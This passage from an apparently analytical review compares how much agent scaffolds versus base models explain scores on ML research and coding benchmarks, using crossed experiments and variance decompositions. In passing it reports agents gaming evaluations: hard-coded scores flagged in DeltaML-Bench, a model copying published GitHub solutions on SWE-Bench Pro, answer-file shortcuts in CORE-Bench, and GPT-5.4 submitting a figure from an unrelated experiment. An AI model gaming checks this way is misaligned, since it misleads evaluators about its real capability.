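| AIRA-dojo | none known | 39.5 | 25.8 |
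| PiEvolve | not known | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| AIRA2, one processor | none | 56.8 | 41.1 |
| MARS | web search | 60.4 | 54.4 |
| MLEvolve | library of models | 64.1 | 57.8 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | knowledge base | 69.6 | 61.1 |

The same model's medal rate ranges from 25.8% to 61.1% across scaffolds, a spread of 35 points. In AIRA2, switching from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 14 points. Scaffolds may not explain the whole spread, because the machines differed and Famou-Agent 2.0 may have used test scores in its search. PiEvolve and MLEvolve also have 12-hour entries on the leaderboard, and any other entries they have are longer. Without Famou-Agent 2.0, the spread is still 32 points.

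AIRA2 scored 15 points higher than AIRA-dojo on medal rate and 17 higher on percentile rank. This is the best estimate here of the gain from better organisation alone, since neither scaffold seems to use outside knowledge. All three scaffolds above AIRA2 on percentile rank do use it, but their lead doesn't isolate the value of that knowledge, because AIRA2 gave up a fifth of its training data and is designed to run with several workers.

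Ablations within one scaffold separate the two sources better, and they suggest that both produce gains of similar size. In MLEvolve's nine-task test, the human-written model library and the run's memory each added two medals. ML-Master 2.0 lost four medals without its notes from other competitions and three without its notes on the current one, a difference within the noise. The notes from other competitions came from the model's own practice rather than from human solutions, so the loss shows the value of preparation more than of human expertise.

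When a scaffold only reorganises the work, every idea in the winning script comes from the model, so the earlier, lower score underestimated what the model could do. But if the scaffold supplies winners' lessons, part of the improvement is due to the people who wrote those lessons. Both kinds of gain still matter for estimating what a released model will be used to do, and imported lessons can be cheap. MLE-InsightForge's notes cost $903 to produce, and any agent that reads text can use them.

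## Experiments that run several models in several scaffolds

An ablation holds the model fixed, while most pairs of leaderboard entries differ in both model and scaffold. A crossed experiment runs every model in every scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same budget. It measures how much the models differ on average, how much the scaffolds differ, and whether a scaffold helps one model more than another. Running two models in two scaffolds on the full MLE-bench, with three runs of each combination, would take 21,600 GPU-hours at the default settings, so most teams use fewer tasks, shorter runs or smaller models.

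### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on research code

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) contains 48 tasks built from published machine learning papers. The agent receives a paper, its code, the dataset and the paper's reported score, which it has to beat. The code is often untidy, so the agent may have to repair it first.

They ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in two scaffolds. They adapted the Modular scaffold, a standard tool-use loop, from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own. ARG, their own scaffold, explores a tree of solutions, develops several promising ones in parallel and prompts the model to analyse its failures. Each agent had 24 hours per task on an H100 GPU, split into either four runs of six hours or two runs of twelve. The table gives the percentage of runs that beat the published score:

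| Base model | Modular, 6 h | ARG, 6 h | Modular, 12 h | ARG, 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 33.9 | 15.6 | 49.0 |

In six-hour runs, switching from the Modular scaffold to ARG raised GPT-5's score by 24.5 points and Claude's by 5.7. In 12-hour runs, it raised GPT-5's score by 33.4 points and lowered Claude's by 3.1. With six hours, Claude was 15 points ahead of GPT-5 in Modular but 4 points behind in ARG, so a tester who had only the Modular scaffold would have badly underrated GPT-5.

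GPT-5 made this gain with slightly fewer tokens per run in ARG than in Modular (10.3 million against 11.2 million) and in less time (2.4 hours against 4.2). In the six-hour runs, Claude used eight times as many tokens in ARG as in Modular, for a much smaller gain. In the 12-hour runs, Claude in ARG stopped after 0.8 hours on average, which may be why it fell behind.

ARG seems to have fixed a weakness that only GPT-5 had. In Modular, GPT-5 never succeeded on graph and molecule tasks, while Claude succeeded in 17.9% of runs. On image tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 6.5% of runs and Claude in 27.2%. In ARG, both models succeeded in 17.9% of runs on graph and molecule tasks, and their success rates on image tasks were within about two percentage points of each other.

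Cheating complicates the comparison. The benchmark's audit flagged a third of Claude's six-hour Modular runs and 10.9% of GPT-5's for violations such as returning a hard-coded score. It flagged no ARG runs. Serious violations invalidate a run, so some of the gain may come from agents cheating less. But even if every flagged GPT-5 run had succeeded honestly, GPT-5 would have reached only about 20% in Modular, compared with 33.9% in ARG. For Claude, the flagged share is much larger than the 5.7-point difference between the scaffolds, so that difference is weak evidence of which scaffold searches better.

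The three researchers work for Algorithmic Research Group, which built ARG. They ran no ablations, so it isn't clear which part of the scaffold helped GPT-5.

### Dividing the variance of a grid

The variance of a grid of scores splits exactly into three parts. Let $\bar S$ be the average of all the scores, $\bar S_m$ the average for model $m$ over all scaffolds, and $\bar S_c$ the average for scaffold $c$ over all models. Then

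$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m(\bar S_m)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_c(\bar S_c)}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(S(m,c) - \bar S_m - \bar S_c + \bar S\big)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The model term is large if some models do better than others on average, and the scaffold term is large if some scaffolds do. The interaction is what remains after predicting each score from those averages.

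In the six-hour DeltaML-Bench runs, the scaffold accounts for 65% of the variance in scores, the interaction between model and scaffold for 25% and the model for 9%. The overall average is 24.5. The models' averages, 27.35 and 21.65, are each 2.85 points from it, a variance of 8.1. The scaffolds' averages, 16.95 and 32.05, are each 7.55 points from it, a variance of 57.0. If the model and scaffold effects simply added, GPT-5 in ARG would score 29.2 (24.5 − 2.85 + 7.55). It scored 33.9, and the other three scores also differ from their predictions by 4.7 points, so the interaction variance is 22.1.

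In the 12-hour runs, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for about half of the variance and the scaffold for a third. How much ARG adds therefore depends heavily on the model.

Like the Shapley shares, these percentages depend on which scaffolds are in the comparison. Chen and colleagues ran three scaffolds with two Gemini models on MLE-bench. Across all three, the scaffold accounts for 72% of the variance and the model for 28%. If MARS is excluded, the model accounts for 89% and the scaffold for 8%.

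### Smaller models, and scaffolds with their own models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, 2026) trained small open models from the Qwen3 family on machine learning engineering. For comparison, they ran the models without this training in several scaffolds, giving another grid of models crossed with scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. MLE-Dojo is a separate set of 62 Kaggle tasks with its own scaffold, MLE-Agent, and a score based on the agent's rank among human competitors.

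| Base model | Lite medals (of 22): ReAct | AIDE | AIRA-dojo | MLE-Dojo score: MLE-Agent | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 29.1 | 26.0 |

The 14B model won more medals in AIDE and the 30B model won more in AIRA-dojo. These differences of two or three medals could be luck, but the MLE-Dojo results are clearer. Switching from MLE-Agent to AIDE quadrupled the smaller model's score and slightly lowered the larger one's. Most of this is probably due to how often the agent made a valid submission. Qwen3-14B did so on 27% of tasks in MLE-Agent and 74% in AIDE, while Qwen3-30B did so on 71% and 60%. AIDE's fixed cycle of drafting and repairing helped the smaller model, which had often failed to finish.

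Qwen3-30B isn't clearly the better model, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. The grid shows that different scaffolds suit different models, but it's weaker evidence that better models gain less from scaffolds.

Training can also make a model work better in some scaffolds than in others. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on transcripts from a Claude model, its rate of valid submissions rose from 60% to 66% in AIDE but fell from 71% to 18% in MLE-Agent. When they instead trained it by reinforcement learning on 848 synthetic tasks, the rate rose to 77% in AIDE and 84% in MLE-Agent, although the training used only the ReAct scaffold. Some interactions between model and scaffold may therefore come from how developers train models.

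*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested commercial scaffolds on more open-ended research. It took five award-winning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent their own. The score is the agent's result divided by the original paper's. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.621, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.240, and GPT-5 in ResearchGym's own scaffold averaged 0.394.

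Each scaffold had its own model, so this isn't a crossed experiment. The budgets also differed, with 24 hours and $20 per task for the commercial agents and 12 hours and $10 for the researchers' own agent. The averages depend heavily on whether an agent finished. Claude Code produced no valid result on three of the five tasks, and those tasks count as zero, but it scored 0.985 to Codex's 0.979 on a task about learning new image classes over time. Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the best existing method supplied with that task would score about 0.99.

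Garikaparthi and colleagues changed their own scaffold while keeping GPT-5. In one version they added a tool for running experiments in parallel, and the average score fell to 0.132. On one task, the agent saw empty logs from three running jobs, assumed they had failed, and cancelled them. The size of the drop is uncertain because it compares single runs with averages of three. They also tried ML-Master, which had been among the best scaffolds on MLE-bench, but it did poorly, so a scaffold that does well in Kaggle competitions won't necessarily help with research that requires a new idea.

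### SWE-Bench Pro V2 and the small scaffold effect

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a much smaller scaffold effect in a larger crossed experiment. Their benchmark has 642 tasks in which an agent changes real software and hidden tests check the result. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, with 50 minutes per task and one counted attempt each, 5,778 runs in all. The scaffold mini-swe-agent gives the model a single command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

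| Base model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 barely changed from one scaffold to another, but the score of Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied by 7.5 points. Dan and colleagues also broke down the variance in individual outcomes (solved or failed). The task explains 31.7% of it, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. None of these explains the other 65%, which includes luck. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

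The 0.29% isn't comparable with the 65% for DeltaML-Bench, because the two are shares of different totals. One is a share of the variance between agents' average scores, and the other is a share of the variance between single attempts, most of which comes from hard tasks and luck. To put them on the same scale, one can divide each variance by $\bar S(1-\bar S)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with average success rate $\bar S$. For SWE-Bench Pro V2 this reproduces the published figures to within 0.1 points. The last three columns give each factor's percentage of the variance between single attempts:

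| Experiment | Budget | Average success (%) | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, Chen and colleagues | 24 h | 36.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaML-Bench | 6 h | 24.5 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| DeltaML-Bench | 12 h | 26.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, all 642 tasks | 50 min | 93.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 51 hard tasks | 50 min | 74.9 | 12.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

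A scaffold that more than tripled GPT-5's success rate explains only 3% of the variance on this scale, so a small percentage doesn't mean the scaffold is unimportant. The scaffold effect is still about ten times as large on the research tasks as on the software tasks.

Part of the reason is that agents already score so high on SWE-Bench Pro V2 that they have little room to improve. On the 51 hard tasks, which Dan and colleagues chose because several model families failed them, the scaffold's share triples and Inkling's range widens from 7.5 to 21.6 points. But the model's share grows even more, to 12%, so high scores can't be why the model matters more than the scaffold there.

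The scaffolds in that experiment are also more alike. All three let the model work through a task in its own way and differ mainly in the tools they provide, whereas MARS and ARG change how the agent searches for a solution. If MARS is left out of the MLE-bench grid, the scaffold's share there falls from 4.0% to 0.1%, even though the tasks still last 24 hours, so long tasks alone don't produce a large scaffold effect.

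The tasks also differ. An agent fixing software can often check a change in seconds by running tests, and it is finished when the software behaves as the instructions require. On a Kaggle problem a better score is nearly always possible, and each attempt may take hours. Over 24 hours a scaffold can decide many times, well or badly, which idea to try next, what to remember and which result to submit. It has few such decisions to make in 50 minutes. Both results can therefore be true, and the MLE-bench result is more relevant to machine learning research.

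### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. They conclude that model rankings are unreliable unless researchers either use one disclosed scaffold for every model or run every model in every scaffold, with at least two of each.

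Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold controls whether a run keeps making progress, how quickly relevant information drops out of the prompt, and how long an error goes uncorrected. A model receives only the text that the scaffold sends it and retains nothing between calls, so it gets information about an error only if the scaffold passes it on. A better model makes fewer errors, but they argue that it can't make up for missing feedback.

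One study ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved scaffold compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full scaffold also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while models in the same scaffold differed by at most 5.0 points. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons.

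The ratio of 7.8 is partly a result of the design, because Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They acknowledge that the ratio isn't universal, and that "comparable" models are hard to define when leaderboard scores also depend on scaffolds.

The reversals are weak evidence because the differences between the models may be luck. Each score averages 200 attempts. Even if luck accounts for only a third of the variance between attempts, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and three identical models would differ by about as much as these three did. In the minimal scaffold, one attempt separated GLM-5.1 from Kimi K2.6. The gain from the full scaffold is better supported, since all three models showed it. On the scale of the table above, the scaffold explains about 0.7% of the variance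 between attempts, not far from the 0.3% in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so the scaffold effects in the two papers are much closer than their descriptions suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also cite larger gaps on public leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard scaffold were within 4.9 points of each other. But Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and found that one model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 tasks. Some of the gap between scaffolds may come from how easily an agent can reach the published solutions in each one.

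No one seems to have published a direct reply to Zhang and colleagues. The best opposing evidence is an independent experiment reported in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b in two scaffolds across eight scientific fields, with more than 25,000 runs in total. In a statistical model of which runs succeeded, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

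This doesn't refute the position paper, because the two scaffolds were both simple loops and the three models were far apart in ability. In another experiment, they gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On predicting material properties with machine learning, one or two steps were enough to beat the usual score. On harder scientific problems, such as identifying an unknown molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Advice from a scaffold therefore seems to help a lot with machine learning engineering.

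The SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid is a closer test. Zhang and colleagues write that their thesis would fail if models of comparable ability varied more than scaffolds on long tasks. By their measure, the variance between models in this grid is about 4.6 times that between scaffolds. Most of the variance between models comes from Inkling, which is clearly weaker. Without it, the two variances are roughly equal and probably too small to separate from noise. The grid therefore doesn't refute the thesis, although its 50-minute tasks may not count as long. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with a bare command line as with better tools, so strong models can make up for at least some of what a scaffold lacks.

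### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

Developers increasingly train models to do what scaffolds used to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists planning, tool use, checking and error recovery among the skills moving into the models. Guo, Hao and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain but to divide the work with the models differently. If models take over most of the work, a newly released model should gain less from later scaffolds than older models did.

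Some results from these experiments fit this prediction. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, scores varied across scaffolds by 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 points for Kimi K2.6. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, scores for the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by 0.9 and 1.7 points. But the two experiments used different tasks and scaffolds, and the newer models had little room to improve.

On MLE-bench, a general coding agent now does better than most specialised scaffolds. Li and colleagues measured 73.3% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which is higher than any public leaderboard entry without a leakage flag, though their machines were much faster. Praxist scored 6.7 points higher than Claude Code, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% for another specialised scaffold in one run with 48 hours per task. These two specialised scaffolds lead the general agent by 3 to 7 points, whereas MARS led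 AIDE by 20 points or more with the same model.

These figures don't isolate the scaffold, because the agents ran on different models. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model in Praxist, is weaker than Opus 4.8, the scaffold adds more than 6.7 points. Running Opus 4.8 in Praxist, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, would show how much the scaffold adds. Claude Code is also a substantial scaffold. Zhang and colleagues point out that Anthropic redesigned Claude Code's components as models improved instead of removing them.

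Gains in points must also shrink as scores approach 100%, so the share of failures a scaffold removes is a fairer measure. Replacing AIDE with MARS removed 26% of failures with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35% with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Praxist failed on 15 tasks, a quarter fewer than Claude Code's 20. The memory digests that Tam and colleagues tested closed a similar share of the gap to a gold medal for weak and strong models. None of these comparisons shows the gain shrinking on research tasks, though they cover few models.

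Some scaffold gains are more likely to disappear than others. The Qwen3 results suggest that a scaffold that repairs crashes or ensures a valid submission helps weak models most, and developers can train models to do both. But training can't give a model more GPUs or a longer run. An agent that has all the labels also can't hide some of them from itself, but the hidden scoring in AIRA2 did this for it.

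## Later scores on research reproduction and replication benchmarks

Four other benchmarks are closer to research than Kaggle contests. In CORE-Bench, the agent reruns a published paper's code. In PaperBench, it writes a paper's code from scratch, and in MLRC-Bench it tries to find a better method for an open problem. RE-Bench has longer engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. For each benchmark, the table gives an early score for one or two models, the best later score for the same model, and the best score for a newer model, all in per cent.

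| Benchmark | Early score | Same model later | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | GPT-5, 26.7 | 84.6 (corrected tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6, 100 (corrected tasks) |
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5, 42.2 | 77.8, or 95.5 after regrading | Claude Opus 4.6, 100 (corrected tasks) |
| PaperBench, full grading | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21 | none | GLM-5, 33.7 |
| MLRC-Bench | gemini-exp-1206, 9.3 | none | none |
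| RE-Bench | GPT-5, 38.2 | none | Claude Opus 4.6, 97.4 |

Only CORE-Bench shows large gains for already released models, as MLE-bench does. The third column has gaps for the other three benchmarks because nobody seems to have published the relevant runs, so the gaps aren't evidence that scaffolds fail to help.

### Claude Code and CORE-Agent

Siegel and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* from papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, after checking that each paper's code still ran. In the Hard version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file but no set-up instructions. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as the value of one result in a figure. A program compares the answers with the results of three manual runs, allowing for some variation. The top score at the time was around 20%.

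Siegel and colleagues also adapted the general-purpose AutoGPT into CORE-Agent, a scaffold for these tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) later tested many models on the 45 Hard tasks, both in CORE-Agent and in its own general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in CORE-Agent and 35.6% in the general-purpose scaffold. Opus 4.5 also scored higher in CORE-Agent, but its 42.2% there was lower than the older Opus 4.1's score.

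Within days, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got 77.8%. The leaderboard team checked the result and announced it in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Their leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has Claude Code scores for four models:

| Base model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33.3 | 46.7 | +13.3 |
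| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 44.4 | 62.2 | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 42.2 | 77.8 | +35.6 |

Each score comes from one run of 45 tasks, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The 16-task gap for Opus 4.5 is much harder to explain that way. Claude Code also cost less with that model, at $87 for the whole benchmark compared with $169, so the gain didn't come from spending more on model calls.

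Carlini also found grading errors. The team regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and dropped a task whose code needed a file from a dead link. These corrections raised the score from 77.8% to 95.5%. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough for the errors to matter. In all, the score rose 53 points in under two weeks. About two-thirds of that rise came with the change of scaffold and a third from the corrections.

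The team had two guesses about the cause of the scaffold effect. Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have begun to hinder stronger ones.

### Four scaffolds on the corrected tasks

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found more faults in CORE-Bench by examining agents' logs. Fifteen of the original tasks contained errors, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already held the results. The researchers fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39 tasks in the corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1.

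They ran three models in CORE-Agent, in OpenCode and in the scaffold made by each model's developer, which is Claude Code for Anthropic and Codex CLI for OpenAI:

| Base model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 51.3 |

CORE-Agent is the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Compared with the developer's scaffold, it raises Opus 4.6's score by 7.7 points but lowers Opus 4.5's by 7.7 and GPT-5.4's by 43.6. If the variance in this grid is divided as in the crossed experiments, model and scaffold each account for about a fifth and their interaction for nearly three-fifths. Most of the interaction comes from GPT-5.4's poor score in CORE-Agent. The comparison is imperfect because the Claude models used extended reasoning in Claude Code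 but not in CORE-Agent.

These results fit poorly with both guesses about Opus 4.5. If CORE-Agent limited strong models' scores, Opus 4.6 should not have solved every task with it, and if Anthropic's tuning were decisive, Opus 4.6 should have scored highest with Claude Code.

Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 also shrank, from 35.6 points on the original tasks to 7.7 points, or three tasks, on the later version. Between the two versions, the model's score rose by 40 points in CORE-Agent and 12 in Claude Code. I would not expect better tasks and grading to help one scaffold so much more than the other, so something else about the CORE-Agent runs probably changed too. The original 35.6-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of Claude Code's advantage.

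GPT-5 is a better example of an older model gaining from later scaffolds. Its better score on the original leaderboard is 26.7%, and in Codex CLI it solved 84.6% of the corrected tasks, 58 points more. Even if the corrections added 18 points, as they did for Opus 4.5, about 40 points of the gain would remain. Newer OpenAI models reached 97.4% in the same scaffold, so changing models there added much less, about 13 points.

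GPT-5's high score probably isn't due to developers tuning Codex CLI to the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues also wrote 19 tasks from other fields, mainly engineering and physics, and GPT-5 solved 89.5% of them. In a small trial with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers outside the benchmark, and took about twice as long without the agent as with it. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help, although the people judging it were also coauthors of the study.

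### Why model and scaffold effects are hard to separate

Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode. It failed seven tasks with each scaffold but failed only one task with both, so the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Taking the best result from the three scaffolds on each task would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100%. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve.

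The scores alone are not enough to tell whether Opus 4.5's combined 100% across three scaffolds comes from differences between the scaffolds or from retrying. If Opus 4.5 had failed on random tasks at the rates in the table, CORE-Agent and OpenCode would have shared 1.3 failed tasks on average, and the three scaffolds together would have solved every task nearly 90% of the time. Running one scaffold three times and pooling the results would show how much of the 100% comes from retrying. Nadgir and colleagues reran some agents, but only in Codex CLI.

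The logs are better evidence, because the scaffolds failed for different reasons, which wouldn't happen if the failures were random. Across the three models, OpenCode had 20 failures, all from running out of time, failing to install software or giving up. CORE-Agent had 26, of which 14 came from wrong calculations or the wrong metric.

The same model also worked differently in different scaffolds. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the printed output of the paper's unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. In CORE-Agent, the shares were 21% and 31%. Reading a figure worked 93% of the time after a clean run but about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code. Agents that diagnosed and repaired an error succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for agents that rewrote the program. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents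 had tried both, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Codex CLI agents made direct repairs 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent agents 49%.

One task shows how hard the two effects are to separate. The agent had to reproduce an accuracy measure from a classification program. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder, so the input was empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's reported results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 faced the same kind of broken link, recreated the link and solved the task. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 instead hit a crash caused by a long file path, which it fixed by changing one setting.

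GPT-5.4's failure can be attributed to CORE-Agent, because the links were broken, or to the model, because another model repaired them. Both descriptions are correct, and no rule for dividing credit can settle which to use. Nadgir and colleagues write more generally that the scaffold limits the routes to an answer and the model determines how well the agent uses them. A model's CORE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the scaffold is named, and testing a scaffold with a few models doesn't show how well it will work with the next one.

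### PaperBench

OpenAI's PaperBench tests replication by giving an agent one of 20 machine learning papers without its code. The agent has to write and run a program that reproduces the results. A language model then grades the submission against a detailed list of requirements, which cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's.

When *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) was released in April 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. Researchers with machine learning PhDs scored 41% in 48 hours, but that figure is the best of three attempts on only three of the papers. They earned most of their credit for writing code, meeting 72.4% of the requirements on code, 20.4% of those on running it and 8.9% of those on results.

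Several later scaffolds use a cheaper variant called Code-Dev, which grades only the code. It covers all 20 papers but leaves out the parts that agents and people find hardest. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% on it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 19.8% for the basic launch scaffold. This comparison greatly overstates the scaffold's effect, because the 19.8% is the launch paper's score for an older Claude model. The 19.8% may not even be a code-only score, since it is so close to that paper's 21% on the full requirements.

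The choice of model also affects the comparison with PaperCoder, a scaffold that *ReproAgent* lists at 45.1%. *Paper2Code* (Seo et al., 2025) reports 60.9% for PaperCoder with o3, so some of the 28.6-point gap between ReproAgent and PaperCoder comes from which PaperCoder result was listed.

The best evidence on the full set comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. They built AiScientist, in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialists for reading the paper, planning, coding and running experiments. The specialists keep their notes, code and results in shared files, so a later one can pick up where an earlier one stopped. The team ran two models in AiScientist and in the two launch scaffolds, on all 20 papers and with 24 hours for each:

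| Base model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3 | 20.6 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 33.7 |

With each model, AiScientist scored 10 to 11 points higher than the better launch scaffold. It cost less per paper than IterativeAgent ($15.67 versus $27.44 with Gemini 3 Flash) but more than BasicAgent ($6.25). With GLM-5, it scored 4.3 points higher than Codex with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, at about a third of the cost.

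Starace and colleagues warn that scores vary a lot between runs. One agent scored 7.6%, 30.4% and 31.8% in three attempts at the same paper. Chen, Chen and colleagues do not report the spread of their PaperBench results, and note that one full evaluation costs about $832 under their grading set-up. But AiScientist beat the better of the two launch scaffolds on every paper with both models (40 comparisons), so luck is unlikely to explain the average gain.

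With these two models, the launch scaffolds scored about the same as the best agent did at launch. This doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are no better at replication, because the two sets of scores had different graders, and GPT-5.4, the later one, may be stricter. No outside team seems to have run Claude 3.5 Sonnet or any other launch model on the full set with a recent scaffold, so PaperBench has no measured post-release gain for those models.

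### MLRC-Bench and RE-Bench

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven tasks from machine learning research competitions. Most of the tasks call for a new method rather than a well-tuned standard one. Agents are scored by how much of the gap between a baseline method and the top human entry they close. The best agent, Google's gemini-exp-1206 in the MLAB scaffold, closed 9.3%. Language models also rated how innovative the agents' ideas were, but these ratings didn't match how well the ideas worked.

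No outside team appears to have published a higher score in a paper. Even so, the 9.3% score is weak evidence of what the model could do, since MLAB did much worse than AIDE with the same model on MLE-bench.

METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists each model's success rate in METR's published run logs, where every attempt counts as a success or a failure. The rate was 1.2% for o1-preview, 19.3% for o3, 38.2% for GPT-5, 62.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97.4% for Opus 4.6. The page doesn't list scaffolds, so it can't show how much of the rise came from them and how much from the models. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 25.0% of attempts, a lower rate than the older GPT-5. With seven tasks, doing badly on one or two can lower a model's rate a lot.

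Intology (2025), a start-up, announced that its system Locus beat human experts on RE-Bench when both had the same resources. The claim is hard to check because the announcement doesn't include a score or the name of the base model. Apart from this claim, no outside team seems to have raised a RE-Bench score.

Intology has since released a new version of Locus. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that this version set a record on another benchmark, PostTrainBench, and beat the human baseline when it had very large amounts of compute. Its compute budget may therefore explain part of its lead.

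### Where scaffolds seem to help most

Scores vary most between scaffolds on CORE-Bench, mostly because agents make mistakes more often with some scaffolds than with others. The developers' own coding agents already solve nearly all the tasks, while a scaffold that suits a model badly can make it fail almost half of them. Further search adds nothing once the code runs and the agent has read the right number, so competition scaffolds like MLEvolve would have little to improve.

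AiScientist allows a more direct comparison between PaperBench and MLE-bench Lite, because Chen, Chen and colleagues ran it on both with the same two models. Removing the shared files lowered its PaperBench score by 6.4 points, about a fifth of the total, and its MLE-bench Lite medal rate by 31.8 points, from 81.8% to 50.0%. The drop in medal rate probably overstates the effect, because medals depend on score thresholds.

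A plausible reason for the difference is feedback. On a Kaggle task, every experiment returns a validation score, and the agent can use a record of past scores to choose what to try next. In PaperBench, the agent can compare its results with the paper's, but it never sees the list of requirements, so it may not know which parts of its code are wrong. Better memory therefore helps less in PaperBench, because the agent has less reliable information to remember.

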